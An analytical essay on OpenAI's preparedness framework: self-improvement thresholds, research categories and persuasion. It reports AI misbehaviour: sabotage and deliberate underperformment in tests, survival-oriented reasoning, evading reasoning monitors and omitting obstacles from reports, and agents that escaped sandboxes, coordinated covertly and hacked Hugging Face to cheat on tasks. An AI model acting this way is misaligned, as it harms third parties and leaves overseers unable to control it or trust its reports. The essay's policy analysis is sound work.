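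On balance, OpenAI has good reason to track self-improvement, because the warning would be most useful before a dangerous model exists. But that reason comes more from the framework's purpose than from its five criteria. By the criteria alone, self-improvement is a much weaker candidate than biology. OpenAI never explained why it tracks self-improvement even though the harm is indirect, when indirect harm is part of the reason other capabilities are left off the list.

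### High: an assistant for every researcher

A model reaches High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer ...", compared with how they worked in 2024. A research engineer writes the code for experiments, runs them and works out why some fail. At this level, the researcher would still decide what to study.

In the other two categories, High describes an ability that makes an existing route to severe harm more dangerous. For self-improvement, High is closer to a deadline for preparations than to a level of danger. OpenAI describes no harm at that threshold. It calls the threshold a "milestone" suggesting that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and says that by then it needs to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that Critical would require.

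The 2024 baseline becomes harder to use every year. Researchers in 2024 already had some help from chatbots and coding assistants, so the comparison isn't with work done without AI. By 2026 they had presumably changed how they worked and what they worked on. To measure the difference properly, OpenAI would have to have some researchers go back to the old tools for several weeks, which would be expensive and unpopular. Asking them how much slower they used to be would be much cheaper, but the estimates would be much less reliable.

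OpenAI defines the High threshold by a model's impact, which nobody can observe until researchers are using the model. OpenAI could in principle test for High earlier by giving a model a good research engineer's tasks and counting how many it completes. But a model might complete most of them and still save little time if people had to check all its work. It might also save a lot of time by doing easy work that the tests leave out.

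### Critical: a generation in four weeks

OpenAI defines Critical as recursive self-improvement, which it equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two signs is enough. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a "generational" improvement in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

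OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to its o3 model as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. If four weeks is one fifth of the original time, the original time was about 20 weeks, close to the gap of just under 19 weeks between the full release of o1 on 5 December 2024 and the release of o3 on 16 April 2025. But OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 that December, 14 weeks later. One fifth of the time from preview to announcement is less than three weeks, and one fifth of the time from the preview to the release of o3 is just over six.

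The lagging indicator can't serve as a warning before the threshold is passed, because OpenAI has to wait several months to see whether the pace lasts. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI would produce about three generations in three months or six in six months, progress that would have taken 15 to 30 months at the 2024 rate.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* puts the delay at about three years of effective progress and concludes that the threshold "fires too late". That estimate is on the high side, since three years of progress would take about seven months at five times the old speed, but even three generations would be a lot to miss. The critique also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare releases, or say how long "several months" is. According to the critique, Anthropic used a twofold speed-up as its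 threshold instead. In OpenAI's example, a twofold speed-up would mean a new generation every ten weeks.

Recent releases show how much the missing definition matters. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, on 3 September. Astra was far better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so one could argue that it was a new generation. If so, that step took 40% of the 20-week baseline, which is two and a half times the 2024 speed. For that one step, progress would pass a twofold threshold but not OpenAI's fivefold one.

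Release dates are a poor guide to the speed of research, however, because a company can develop two models at the same time or hold one back. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* warned in September that GPT-6.1 already existed and that OpenAI could do most of its training within a week. But a new generation also depends on new ideas and an earlier model, which may have taken months to develop. If OpenAI counted only training time, it could get almost any figure it liked for the speed of its research.

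The lagging indicator could also give a false alarm. OpenAI might reach a fivefold speed-up partly by using far more computing power than it had in 2024, with people still making all the important decisions. That progress would be rapid and possibly dangerous, but it wouldn't be fully automated research.

Only the leading indicator, a superhuman research-scientist agent, could give OpenAI time to react, but it is vaguer than the lagging one. OpenAI doesn't say how much of a research scientist's job the agent has to do at a superhuman level. For example, a model could beat every human at shortening a training run and still be bad at choosing which questions to study.

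The critique proposes a replacement based on the work of METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long they take a skilled person. OpenAI would halt when an independent body found that a model could complete two-month tasks with 50% reliability. This threshold would be clearer and would probably be reached earlier. But it would require a good supply of two-month tasks, which are costly to create and check. Long tasks also aren't necessarily an important part of AI research.

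### Five tests of research work

OpenAI introduced its current tests of self-improvement with GPT-5.6. The company replaced one earlier test because models had become too good at it, and another after a review found that some of its problems couldn't be solved under the test conditions.

| Test | What the model has to do | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and resolve 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days | Share of the bugs solved |
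| KernelGen 1P | Write fast, correct low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | Speed compared with a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one chip | Share of the training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a basic open-source model at a set skill within five hours | 0 for no improvement, 1 for matching a professionally tuned version |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning problems, many from recent competitions | Rank among strong solutions generated with extra computing power |

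Debugging is probably the most informative of these tests, because the bugs come from the work the High threshold concerns. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI called this a meaningful improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol but said it was still below its mark for High. OpenAI expects debugging to improve earlier than other research skills, because debugging often requires searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure. If that is right, the test should give some warning before a model reaches High.

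The test also includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover problems from real experiments, either misbehaviour by AI models or flawed training environments, without being told what to look for. These skills are useful for safety work, so a higher score is evidence both that a model could speed up dangerous progress and that it could help people notice when something has gone wrong.

The best human solution on NanoGPT scores 72.38%, which means it cuts the original training time by that share and makes training about 3.6 times as fast. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautioned that success on such a small model doesn't show that an AI can design and run training at the largest scale. This limitation is serious because a failed run at full scale can waste an enormous amount of computing power, and part of a researcher's skill is knowing which small results will still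 hold.

Some of the tests have to guard against cheating. In PostTrainBench Lite, another AI model checks whether the model being tested has trained on the answers, and scores it zero if it has. A model that took such shortcuts in real research could produce impressive results that were wrong, and people would lose time discovering the errors.

The five tests cover a reasonable range of engineering work, enough to tell whether a model is becoming a good research engineer. But they don't come close to measuring the harm. None of them measures how much faster OpenAI's researchers work, let alone whether the company could still oversee its models if those researchers worked five times as fast. The tests are the weakest evidence for the "measurable" criterion in any of the three Tracked Categories.

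### From below High to High in 75 days

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High for self-improvement, and in September the company reached the same conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Its conclusion changed with GPT-6.2 on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra's release. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's determination that GPT-6.2 Astra "meets the High threshold", while GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, does not.

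OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at this level that it was deploying externally, so an unreleased model may have reached the level earlier. For self-improvement, the date a model first reached the level matters more than the release date, because OpenAI can use a model for its own research long before releasing it.

The September finding is harder to defend. In biology, OpenAI treats a model as High when it can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. It didn't take that precaution with GPT-6 Astra, even though the model had solved about four fifths of a set of bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days. OpenAI may have had good reasons, since debugging is only part of a research assistant's job and an assistant has to be useful every day. But if its models were getting close to High, as the November result suggests, a precautionary rating in September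 would have been more consistent with its approach to biology.

### How much faster is AI research?

Other evidence from 2026 shows AI doing a growing share of AI research, though it doesn't show how much this speeds up the research. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. Three days later, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that reasoning models could collaborate with people and each other and carry out research projects.

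OpenAI's strongest statement about research speed may be the High finding itself. Taken literally, it means that GPT-6.2 Astra helps every researcher in the company as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. That would be a remarkable change in two years, but the finding is a judgment that the two kinds of help are equivalent, and it doesn't measure how much sooner a project finishes.

The speedup could be much smaller than it sounds. Suppose debugging takes 30% of a project's time and a model eliminates it. The project still takes 70% of the original time, so it goes only about 1.4 times as fast. To make it five times as fast, AI would have to remove 80% of the time, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run. A model could therefore be an excellent assistant and clearly meet the High threshold, but still be far from the lagging indicator for Critical.

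This calculation would be too pessimistic if AI also changed which experiments people run. A model that correctly predicted which ideas would fail could save weeks of computing time, and one that ran many small projects at once could find improvements that nobody had time to look for. The biggest acceleration would probably come from these better choices, which OpenAI's five tests cover least.

### Security without other safeguards

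When a model reaches High for self-improvement, OpenAI only has to protect it against theft. That protection matters because a thief could use the model to speed up a rival programme with no safeguards. But preventing theft does not address the danger OpenAI describes under Critical, in which its own research moves too fast for it to oversee.

The requirement is also narrower than OpenAI's reason for having the threshold. Of the preparations OpenAI said it would need by this point, it required only security. A High rating in self-improvement doesn't trigger the internal safeguards against misalignment that a High rating in cybersecurity does, even though most of the danger would come from internal use.

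The gap made little practical difference for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was already rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. Both ratings require strong security, so the self-improvement finding added no new safeguard requirement. OpenAI had also increased its monitoring, checked the model's alignment and strengthened its protections against distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for admitting that the model was High. He thought the extra steps were "not nothing" but didn't expect them to be enough when it mattered most.

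He had some reason for doubt. In some tests, the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Such omissions would be especially damaging in research, because a scientist who doesn't hear about a problem may build the next model on a faulty result.

These decisions also get less outside scrutiny than those in OpenAI's other categories. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only Tracked Category without external evaluators in the report on GPT-5.5. The same was true of GPT-6 Astra, which SecureBio tested for biology and Irregular tested for cybersecurity. Outsiders would struggle to run the debugging test because it uses OpenAI's private experiments, but they could run tests like PostTrainBench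 Lite, which uses open-source models and public benchmarks.

Independent testing would matter most near the Critical threshold. OpenAI could admit that a model was High with almost no added burden, because it already had to meet the security requirement. If it found that a model was Critical, it would have to halt development, and it would be judging the model against a threshold with no agreed definition of a generation or of a superhuman researcher.

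## Five capabilities held back for research

OpenAI puts a capability in its research tier for one of two reasons. Either the capability needs more research and threat modelling before OpenAI can measure it rigorously, or it causes no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards that OpenAI relies on for its tracked risks. The first reason should stop applying as tests and threat models improve, but better tests wouldn't change the second, because it depends on how the capability leads to harm.

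OpenAI gave individual reasons for its decision on only three of the five categories. The reasons in this table for sandbagging and undermining safeguards are inferences from the definitions.

| Research Category | What a model would be able to do | Likely reason | Criterion it appears to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, enough for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Immature threat model | Measurable |
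| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gain resources and cause severe harm through crime | Immature threat model | Measurable, and perhaps plausible |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create a radiological threat, or develop or obtain a nuclear one undetected | Secrecy prevents full study | Measurable |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in a safety test than in real use | Indirect harm | Severe, because it causes no severe harm by itself |
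| Undermining safeguards | Deceive overseers or sabotage the controls around it | Indirect harm | Severe, for the same reason |

None of the five criteria mentions mature threat models. The "plausible" criterion requires only an identifiable causal pathway, and a rough one should be enough. An immature threat model therefore mainly makes the "measurable" criterion harder to meet, because it is hard to design a test that tracks a harm nobody has described in detail.

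Fortune reported that some experts praised version 2 for putting more emphasis on emerging threats such as replication and the evasion of safeguards. Mowshowitz strongly disliked the same change because he thought autonomy was emerging too fast for OpenAI to stop tracking it. Both reactions make sense, since OpenAI gave these dangers separate names and definitions but removed the risk levels that could have held up a release.

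### Sandbagging and undermining safeguards

OpenAI defines both of these categories as an "ability and propensity". In biology it measures only ability, because a terrorist would supply the intention. But a model that can sabotage its own safeguards is dangerous only if it is inclined to or is told to. Testers can learn a lot about ability by giving a model a task and the best available tools. Propensity is harder to test, because it can change with the wording of a prompt, and a model that tends to deceive people may also deceive its testers.

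Researchers have still measured some of this. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo told the model to sabotage another model's training, for example by planting a hidden weakness. GPT-5.3-Codex's best of ten attempts at each task averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex also did better than human experts. But the tasks were short, and Apollo didn't test whether the model could hide its sabotage from realistic monitoring.

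The model rarely deceived people without being told to, but it sometimes underperformed on purpose on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a reason to. It sometimes mentioned "optimizing for survival" in its written reasoning, by avoiding limits on its deployment.

This matters for the biology results, because counting refusals as correct doesn't catch a model that deliberately answers wrong. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, so a few deliberately wrong answers probably didn't change its safeguards. They could matter near the Critical threshold, where a low score allows development to continue.

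These results make it hard to argue that nobody can measure sandbagging or sabotage at all. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that Apollo and three other outside organisations would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. But even excellent tests wouldn't make sandbagging a Tracked Category as long as OpenAI requires that a tracked capability cause severe harm directly.

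### Why OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear weapons

In version 1, nuclear and radiological weapons shared a tracked category with biological and chemical ones. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. OpenAI later moved both nuclear and radiological weapons to the research categories, even though nuclear weapons clearly meet two of the five criteria, since a single one could kill many thousands of people immediately.

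OpenAI explained the move by saying that some basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but building a working weapon takes extensive, classified expertise. Anyone trying to build one also faces physical barriers, including access to fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion), specialised equipment and ballistics. OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

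The secrecy makes it hard to meet the "measurable" criterion. In biology, OpenAI can pay scientists to write troubleshooting questions from their own laboratory work, but people who have solved the equivalent problems in weapons design can't legally share the answers with a company that lacks clearance. OpenAI could test a model on public physics and engineering, but it wouldn't know which remaining gaps matter most to someone building a weapon.

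However, the criterion lets OpenAI "adopt" tests rather than write its own, so a government could run the tests and report the results. Anthropic has worked this way with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The agency's specialists have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had also built a classifier, a program that tries to tell worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

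The specialists' tests are better evidence because the classifier only detects what users are asking about, not how much a model could help them. If people with the necessary secrets can test one company's models, measurement is possible in principle, but doing it routinely may still be impractical. OpenAI has to test a Tracked Category at each covered deployment. It released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 within about four months in 2026, and a government laboratory would have to keep up with that pace.

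Secrecy would also make the results hard to check. OpenAI might be able to publish only whether a model had passed, and members of the Safety Advisory Group without clearance might not see much more. That would seriously limit a policy that promises to publish test results, but it wouldn't make the risk fail the "measurable" criterion. Nuclear risk seems to fail that criterion because of the testing arrangements, which OpenAI and the government could change.

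Nuclear risk probably meets the "plausible" criterion, despite the physical barriers. A terrorist group that can't get fissile material can't build a bomb, even with good advice on weapon design. Harm is therefore less plausible than in biology, where the materials are easier to obtain. But biology has physical barriers too, and OpenAI set no minimum probability for either. The most plausible user of nuclear advice may be a government that already has some material and equipment but lacks expertise. OpenAI's definition also covers help with *access* to a nuclear threat, so the company evidently considered ways around the barriers.

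It probably also meets "net new". Several governments have had nuclear weapons for decades, but a country or group getting one it couldn't otherwise build would be a new outcome. A harder case is a model that "significantly accelerates" a programme that would have succeeded anyway. The criterion mentions differences in scale, actor and cost, but not time. Getting a weapon five years sooner could still matter enormously, so excluding that case would be odd.

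### Radiological weapons and the missing threshold

Radiological weapons may fail a different criterion, severity. Secrecy is less of an obstacle to studying them because hospitals and industry use radioactive sources. But a radiological attack is much less likely than a nuclear one to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, and cleaning up a contaminated district is unlikely to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe, so it prioritizes them in its research.

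In biology and chemistry, the more severe threat is also the one OpenAI can test, but here it is prioritising the threat it says it can't fully study. That is still reasonable, but progress then depends heavily on the government.

How OpenAI groups risks also affects which ones it tracks. If it had kept the single category from version 1, nuclear weapons would have stayed on the list because of biology tests, as chemical weapons do, even though those tests are even weaker evidence of ability in nuclear engineering than in chemistry.

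Mowshowitz, who objected to most of the other removals, could "live with" this one because he considered biology by far the biggest of the four threats. Ranking as the biggest threat is a good reason for biology to get more effort, but it isn't one of the five criteria, and OpenAI could track a smaller risk with less effort.

OpenAI still guards against nuclear misuse. It trains its models not to help with high-risk requests about building weapons and tests whether they refuse. If it found that a model could provide serious help, its listed response is to strengthen safeguards and consult the US government. But it set no threshold for that response, so it is unclear how much help would trigger it.

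OpenAI has shown little progress since. In May 2026, its *Frontier Governance Framework* repeated the 2025 explanation almost word for word and promised more research on threat models. The framework lists nuclear and radiological attacks among the risks it covers, but none of the examples for its three tiers of weapons risks is nuclear or radiological.

### Replication without any tracked capability

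A model that can copy itself to computers outside its developer's control may be very hard to stop. In version 1, a model reached Critical in autonomy if it could profitably survive and replicate "in the wild" with minimal human instruction. That rating alone would have prevented further development unless OpenAI could reduce the risk.

The definition in version 2 is much more demanding. A model has to be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire enough resources to maintain and expand its operations. It also has to commit crimes that together cause severe harm, on its own initiative or because someone told it to. And it has to do this "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories".

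The last condition makes the definition extremely hard to satisfy. Suppose a model copies itself to thousands of computers. If it breaks into them, it uses a tracked capability, cybersecurity. If the copies go on to make a biological weapon or speed up their own development, they use other tracked capabilities. To satisfy the definition, the model might have to rent the computers with money from fraud, then kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage without hacking anything or making a biological or chemical weapon.

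Fraud on an enormous scale might be enough, and it might even meet the fifth criterion if the copies kept going after banks and police noticed them. This could justify tracking the capability, but it is a strange argument to rely on when replication would also make a cyberattack or a pandemic harder to stop.

OpenAI presumably added the condition to avoid counting the same harm twice. If a model replicates by hacking, the cybersecurity safeguards should already apply. But many of those safeguards work only while OpenAI controls the model. OpenAI can't monitor a copy on someone else's computer, shut it down, or close its user's account, so replication adds a separate danger even when all the harm the copies cause falls under another category.

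Mowshowitz thought the threat was already mature enough to track. He cited RepliBench, a newly published benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, as evidence that models were close to being able to replicate. RepliBench splits replication into component skills, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights. A model that has every skill may still fail to combine them, but OpenAI accepts a similar gap in its biology tests.

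The unclear threat model is a better reason for caution than the lack of tests. It is fairly clear how a model might copy itself, but much less clear what the copies would do next, why they would do it and whether anyone could stop them. OpenAI's definition makes these questions harder to answer because it excludes the most obvious answers.

OpenAI's listed response is to convert replication into a Tracked Category, which involves thresholds, tests and safeguards. Elsewhere in version 2, OpenAI writes that it may promote a Research Category as its understanding matures, which could happen before any model is dangerous. But if OpenAI converts the category only after finding a model that fits the definition, it would start preparing the thresholds, tests and safeguards when the model could already cause severe harm. Converting the category as understanding matures makes much more sense for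 a policy about preparing in advance.

### How long-range autonomy affects the tracked risks

Long-range autonomy has more practical effect than the other Research Categories. If a model has this ability and is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI's listed response is to require a Safeguards Report on misalignment, the danger that the model will act against its developers' intentions.

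This extends a protection that otherwise applies only to cybersecurity. A model that was High in biology and could run a long project alone would need the additional report too, because it could cause harm without anyone misusing it.

In such a report, OpenAI could argue that the model reliably acts on good values or follows its instructions, that monitors would catch a harmful action, or that the system around the model would prevent one. It could also argue that the model isn't capable of acting autonomously. The suggested evidence for that argument is a test of long-range autonomy, a capability OpenAI left off the list partly because it was hard to measure.

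### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

That problem became public in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of leaving out the required safeguards against misalignment. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the accusation had legal consequences because SB 53, a California law that took effect in January, requires large AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Violations can cost millions of dollars.

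OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it needed the extra safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. The company's tests and experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies while it developed better tests.

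Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The text mostly supports him. In the cybersecurity entry, the requirements at High include safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no mention of autonomy. OpenAI writes "in conjunction with" a long-range autonomy capability in a separate description of the risk, where it explains how a model might get past its sandboxes and monitors.

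OpenAI's reading has some basis, however. The safeguards are meant to address that risk, and a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to cause it. The separate entry for long-range autonomy also suggests that OpenAI saw the two as connected. But OpenAI could easily have written autonomy into the requirement if it meant it as a condition. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

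Under either reading, OpenAI needed good evidence about whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it had only proxies. Either the requirement didn't apply because the model lacked this ability, or it did apply and OpenAI might have met it by showing that the model lacked the ability.

The published evidence was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the long scenarios in one outside cyber test. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex made steady progress through operations with many steps, "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, it was the first model OpenAI had seen reliably coordinate an operation over an unstable connection, which required a lot of waiting and guessing.

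OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model could automate a cyber operation from start to finish. That ability overlaps a great deal with long-range autonomy, though an autonomous attack may also require tricking people. If OpenAI couldn't rule out that ability, it is hard to see how it could be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

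California's attorney general would not say whether the office was investigating. The Midas Project's claim that OpenAI broke the framework is plausible but depends on disputed wording. Its stronger criticism is that OpenAI took a precaution for one uncertain ability but not for a closely related one.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models acted for days in ways no human had directed during an internal test of their ability to exploit software flaws. The models had reduced safeguards and no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the controls that isolated them, compromised part of OpenAI's research systems and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI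 had already released, also took part.

The agents were apparently trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and some looked for solutions on other companies' systems. The agents also used a shared software service as a message board to exchange discoveries and divide up the work. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

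Much of the cheating was unnecessary because most of the agents already had the answers they needed. They wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found them. Some recognised that the attack was unauthorised and refused to join it. Another hesitated but continued after a fellow agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

People missed several chances to stop this. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand the significance. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July, the agents had created a new message board. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert led the company to investigate.

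OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In another test after the incident, adding ChatGPT's surrounding instructions and software made attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less frequent. This suggests that ordinary customers faced a much smaller risk, but it also means that OpenAI tested the models most capable of hacking with less protection than it gave the public.

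The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI said the incident didn't affect its own customers' data. OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, which it had never planned to release. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident a day earlier, in which a pre-release model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

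### Were the threat models really immature?

OpenAI may have been right that the threat model for long-range autonomy was immature when it moved the capability to research in April 2025, but that was much harder to maintain by July 2026. The Hugging Face incident showed a detailed pathway in which a model gets stuck on a task, looks for a shortcut, escapes its sandbox and attacks another organisation over several days. This requires neither a malicious user nor a model with the goal of harming anyone. A similar attack on more important systems could do much more damage, so the "plausible" criterion now looks easy to meet.

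Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, connected the incident to February's dispute. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) quotes him arguing that the models "clearly" had long-range autonomy and asking where the safeguards were. The incident doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy five months earlier, since it wasn't the model responsible for the breach, but it does show how quickly a finding that a model lacks autonomy can go out of date.

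Johnston and other critics also thought the models had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which would have required OpenAI to halt development. But Johnston acknowledged that the threshold's wording was open to dispute, because it was unclear whether the flaws the models exploited were of "all severity levels". OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about this and pointed to its ongoing review. In September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, so it evidently hadn't rated the research model Critical.

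Within about six weeks of disclosing the breach, OpenAI had also built a useful evaluation of whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure when it got stuck. The evaluation used the hardest tasks from the test involved in the incident. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The evaluation measures a model's inclination to misbehave in a situation much like the original, so a model could pass and still do something dangerous in a different setting.

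The incident is weaker evidence for tracking the other Research Categories, and it has no bearing on nuclear weapons. The agents undermined safeguards, but the harm came from hacking, which OpenAI already tracked. They shared information and pooled computing power in ways that would help a model replicate, but in its account OpenAI doesn't describe any of them copying itself elsewhere to survive. Even if an agent had copied itself by hacking, that wouldn't have met OpenAI's definition of replication.

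Making long-range autonomy a Tracked Category in 2025 might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI already considered GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity, so it had a reason to protect against misalignment during large-scale internal use. The change would have helped mainly by forcing OpenAI to measure the models' autonomy and decide what protections that autonomy required. But these duties apply to covered deployments, and it is debatable whether an internal test of a research prototype was one.

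By early December 2026, OpenAI hadn't promoted any of the five Research Categories, but it had begun to treat some of their dangers as part of a tracked risk. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI identified two ways the model could lead to severe cyber harm: malicious people could use it, or it could take unauthorised actions by itself. OpenAI said the second required safeguards during internal development as well as after release, and it deployed monitors that can stop such actions automatically.

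This gives long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards more weight in cybersecurity than their place in the research tier suggests, but not in biology, where a model that could run a laboratory project without supervision might be just as worrying. OpenAI has also shown that it can write levels for these abilities. For legal purposes, its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes three tiers of loss of control, based on how autonomously a model can act and how well it can evade monitoring. In May 2026, two months before its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, the company called those tiers "exploratory" except where they concerned self-improvement.

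## Persuasion: dropped from the list, then required by law

Persuasion is the only version 1 category that OpenAI removed from the framework entirely, without moving it to the research tier. Thirteen months later, OpenAI included manipulation in a different policy, which it wrote to show that it complies with the law.

### Ratings under version 1

In 2023, OpenAI defined persuasion as convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them. It reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, and that a model could make all content up to its own skill level almost free to produce. It therefore based the four levels on how skilled the human persuaders were that a model could replace on a mass scale.

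A model rated medium was about as persuasive as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a typical stranger. OpenAI compared this to hiring a large, very cheap workforce of moderate skill. A model rated high matched a "country-wide change agent", a term OpenAI didn't define, and could dramatically affect elections. A model rated critical could get almost anyone to act against their own interest, and OpenAI thought it would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets.

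At least four models reached medium:

| Model | Rating | One result behind it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Medium for text, low for voice | Its text beat professional human articles on political topics in 3 of 12 comparisons |
| o3-mini | Medium | Its arguments beat a random human's about 80–90% of the time, but not those of top writers |
| Deep research | Medium | It also scored 80–90%, but was too slow and costly for mass campaigns |
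| GPT-4.5 | Medium | It tricked another AI model into saying a secret word in 72% of simulated games |

OpenAI's early tests used real people. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races took part in a study of how persuasive the model's voice was. Conversations with the model changed their opinions about 65% as much as conversations with a person did. A week later, the effect of the AI conversations was 0.8%.

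For later models, OpenAI relied on cheaper tests. One used posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, human raters scored how persuasive replies by people and models seemed, from 1 to 5, but the raters didn't have to change their own minds. In another test, the model played a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o, which played someone who had just received $100. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that GPT-4.5 got money in 57% of these games, partly by asking for only $2 or $3. It is unclear how well success against a chatbot predicts success against a person.

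OpenAI knew its tests missed much of what determines real-world risk, such as how people personalise the content, how widely they distribute it and how often others see it. The influence operations OpenAI had detected on its own platform often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance. In its *Deep research System Card*, and again for GPT-4.5, the company wrote that it was reconsidering its approach. In April 2025, it stopped rating persuasion.

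### OpenAI's reasons

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but didn't say which criteria they fail. Severity is the natural guess, because the same sentence mentions OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the economic figure in that definition was the same in 2023, when OpenAI did track persuasion.

OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It cited its work with C2PA, which develops standards for showing where digital content came from, and its support for state laws on the subject in Florida and California. This view is reasonable, but none of the five criteria concerns who has to solve a problem. Pandemics need a response from society too, and OpenAI's entry for biology includes a commitment to help improve public policy. Labels that identify AI content also do little for someone who already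 knows they are talking to a chatbot.

In the meantime, OpenAI relies on its usage rules and on catching people who break them. It also said it would keep studying how models persuade people and form relationships with them.

None of this explains why persuasion isn't a Research Category, since a capability doesn't have to meet the criteria to be one. OpenAI evidently thinks persuasion can contribute to severe harm, because its definition of long-range autonomy includes tricking people when an attack requires it. But it gave no further reason for leaving persuasion out of both tiers.

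### The reaction in April 2025

Mowshowitz had considered persuasion one of the best parts of version 1, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it. He accepted that society could handle some of the milder risks, but thought it could not handle a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. He thought even the high level was too dangerous for OpenAI to leave to others. More generally, he objected that a policy about preparing in advance should cover risks long before they become serious.

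Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected other reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion can be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the decision a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models were "inching up" on it.

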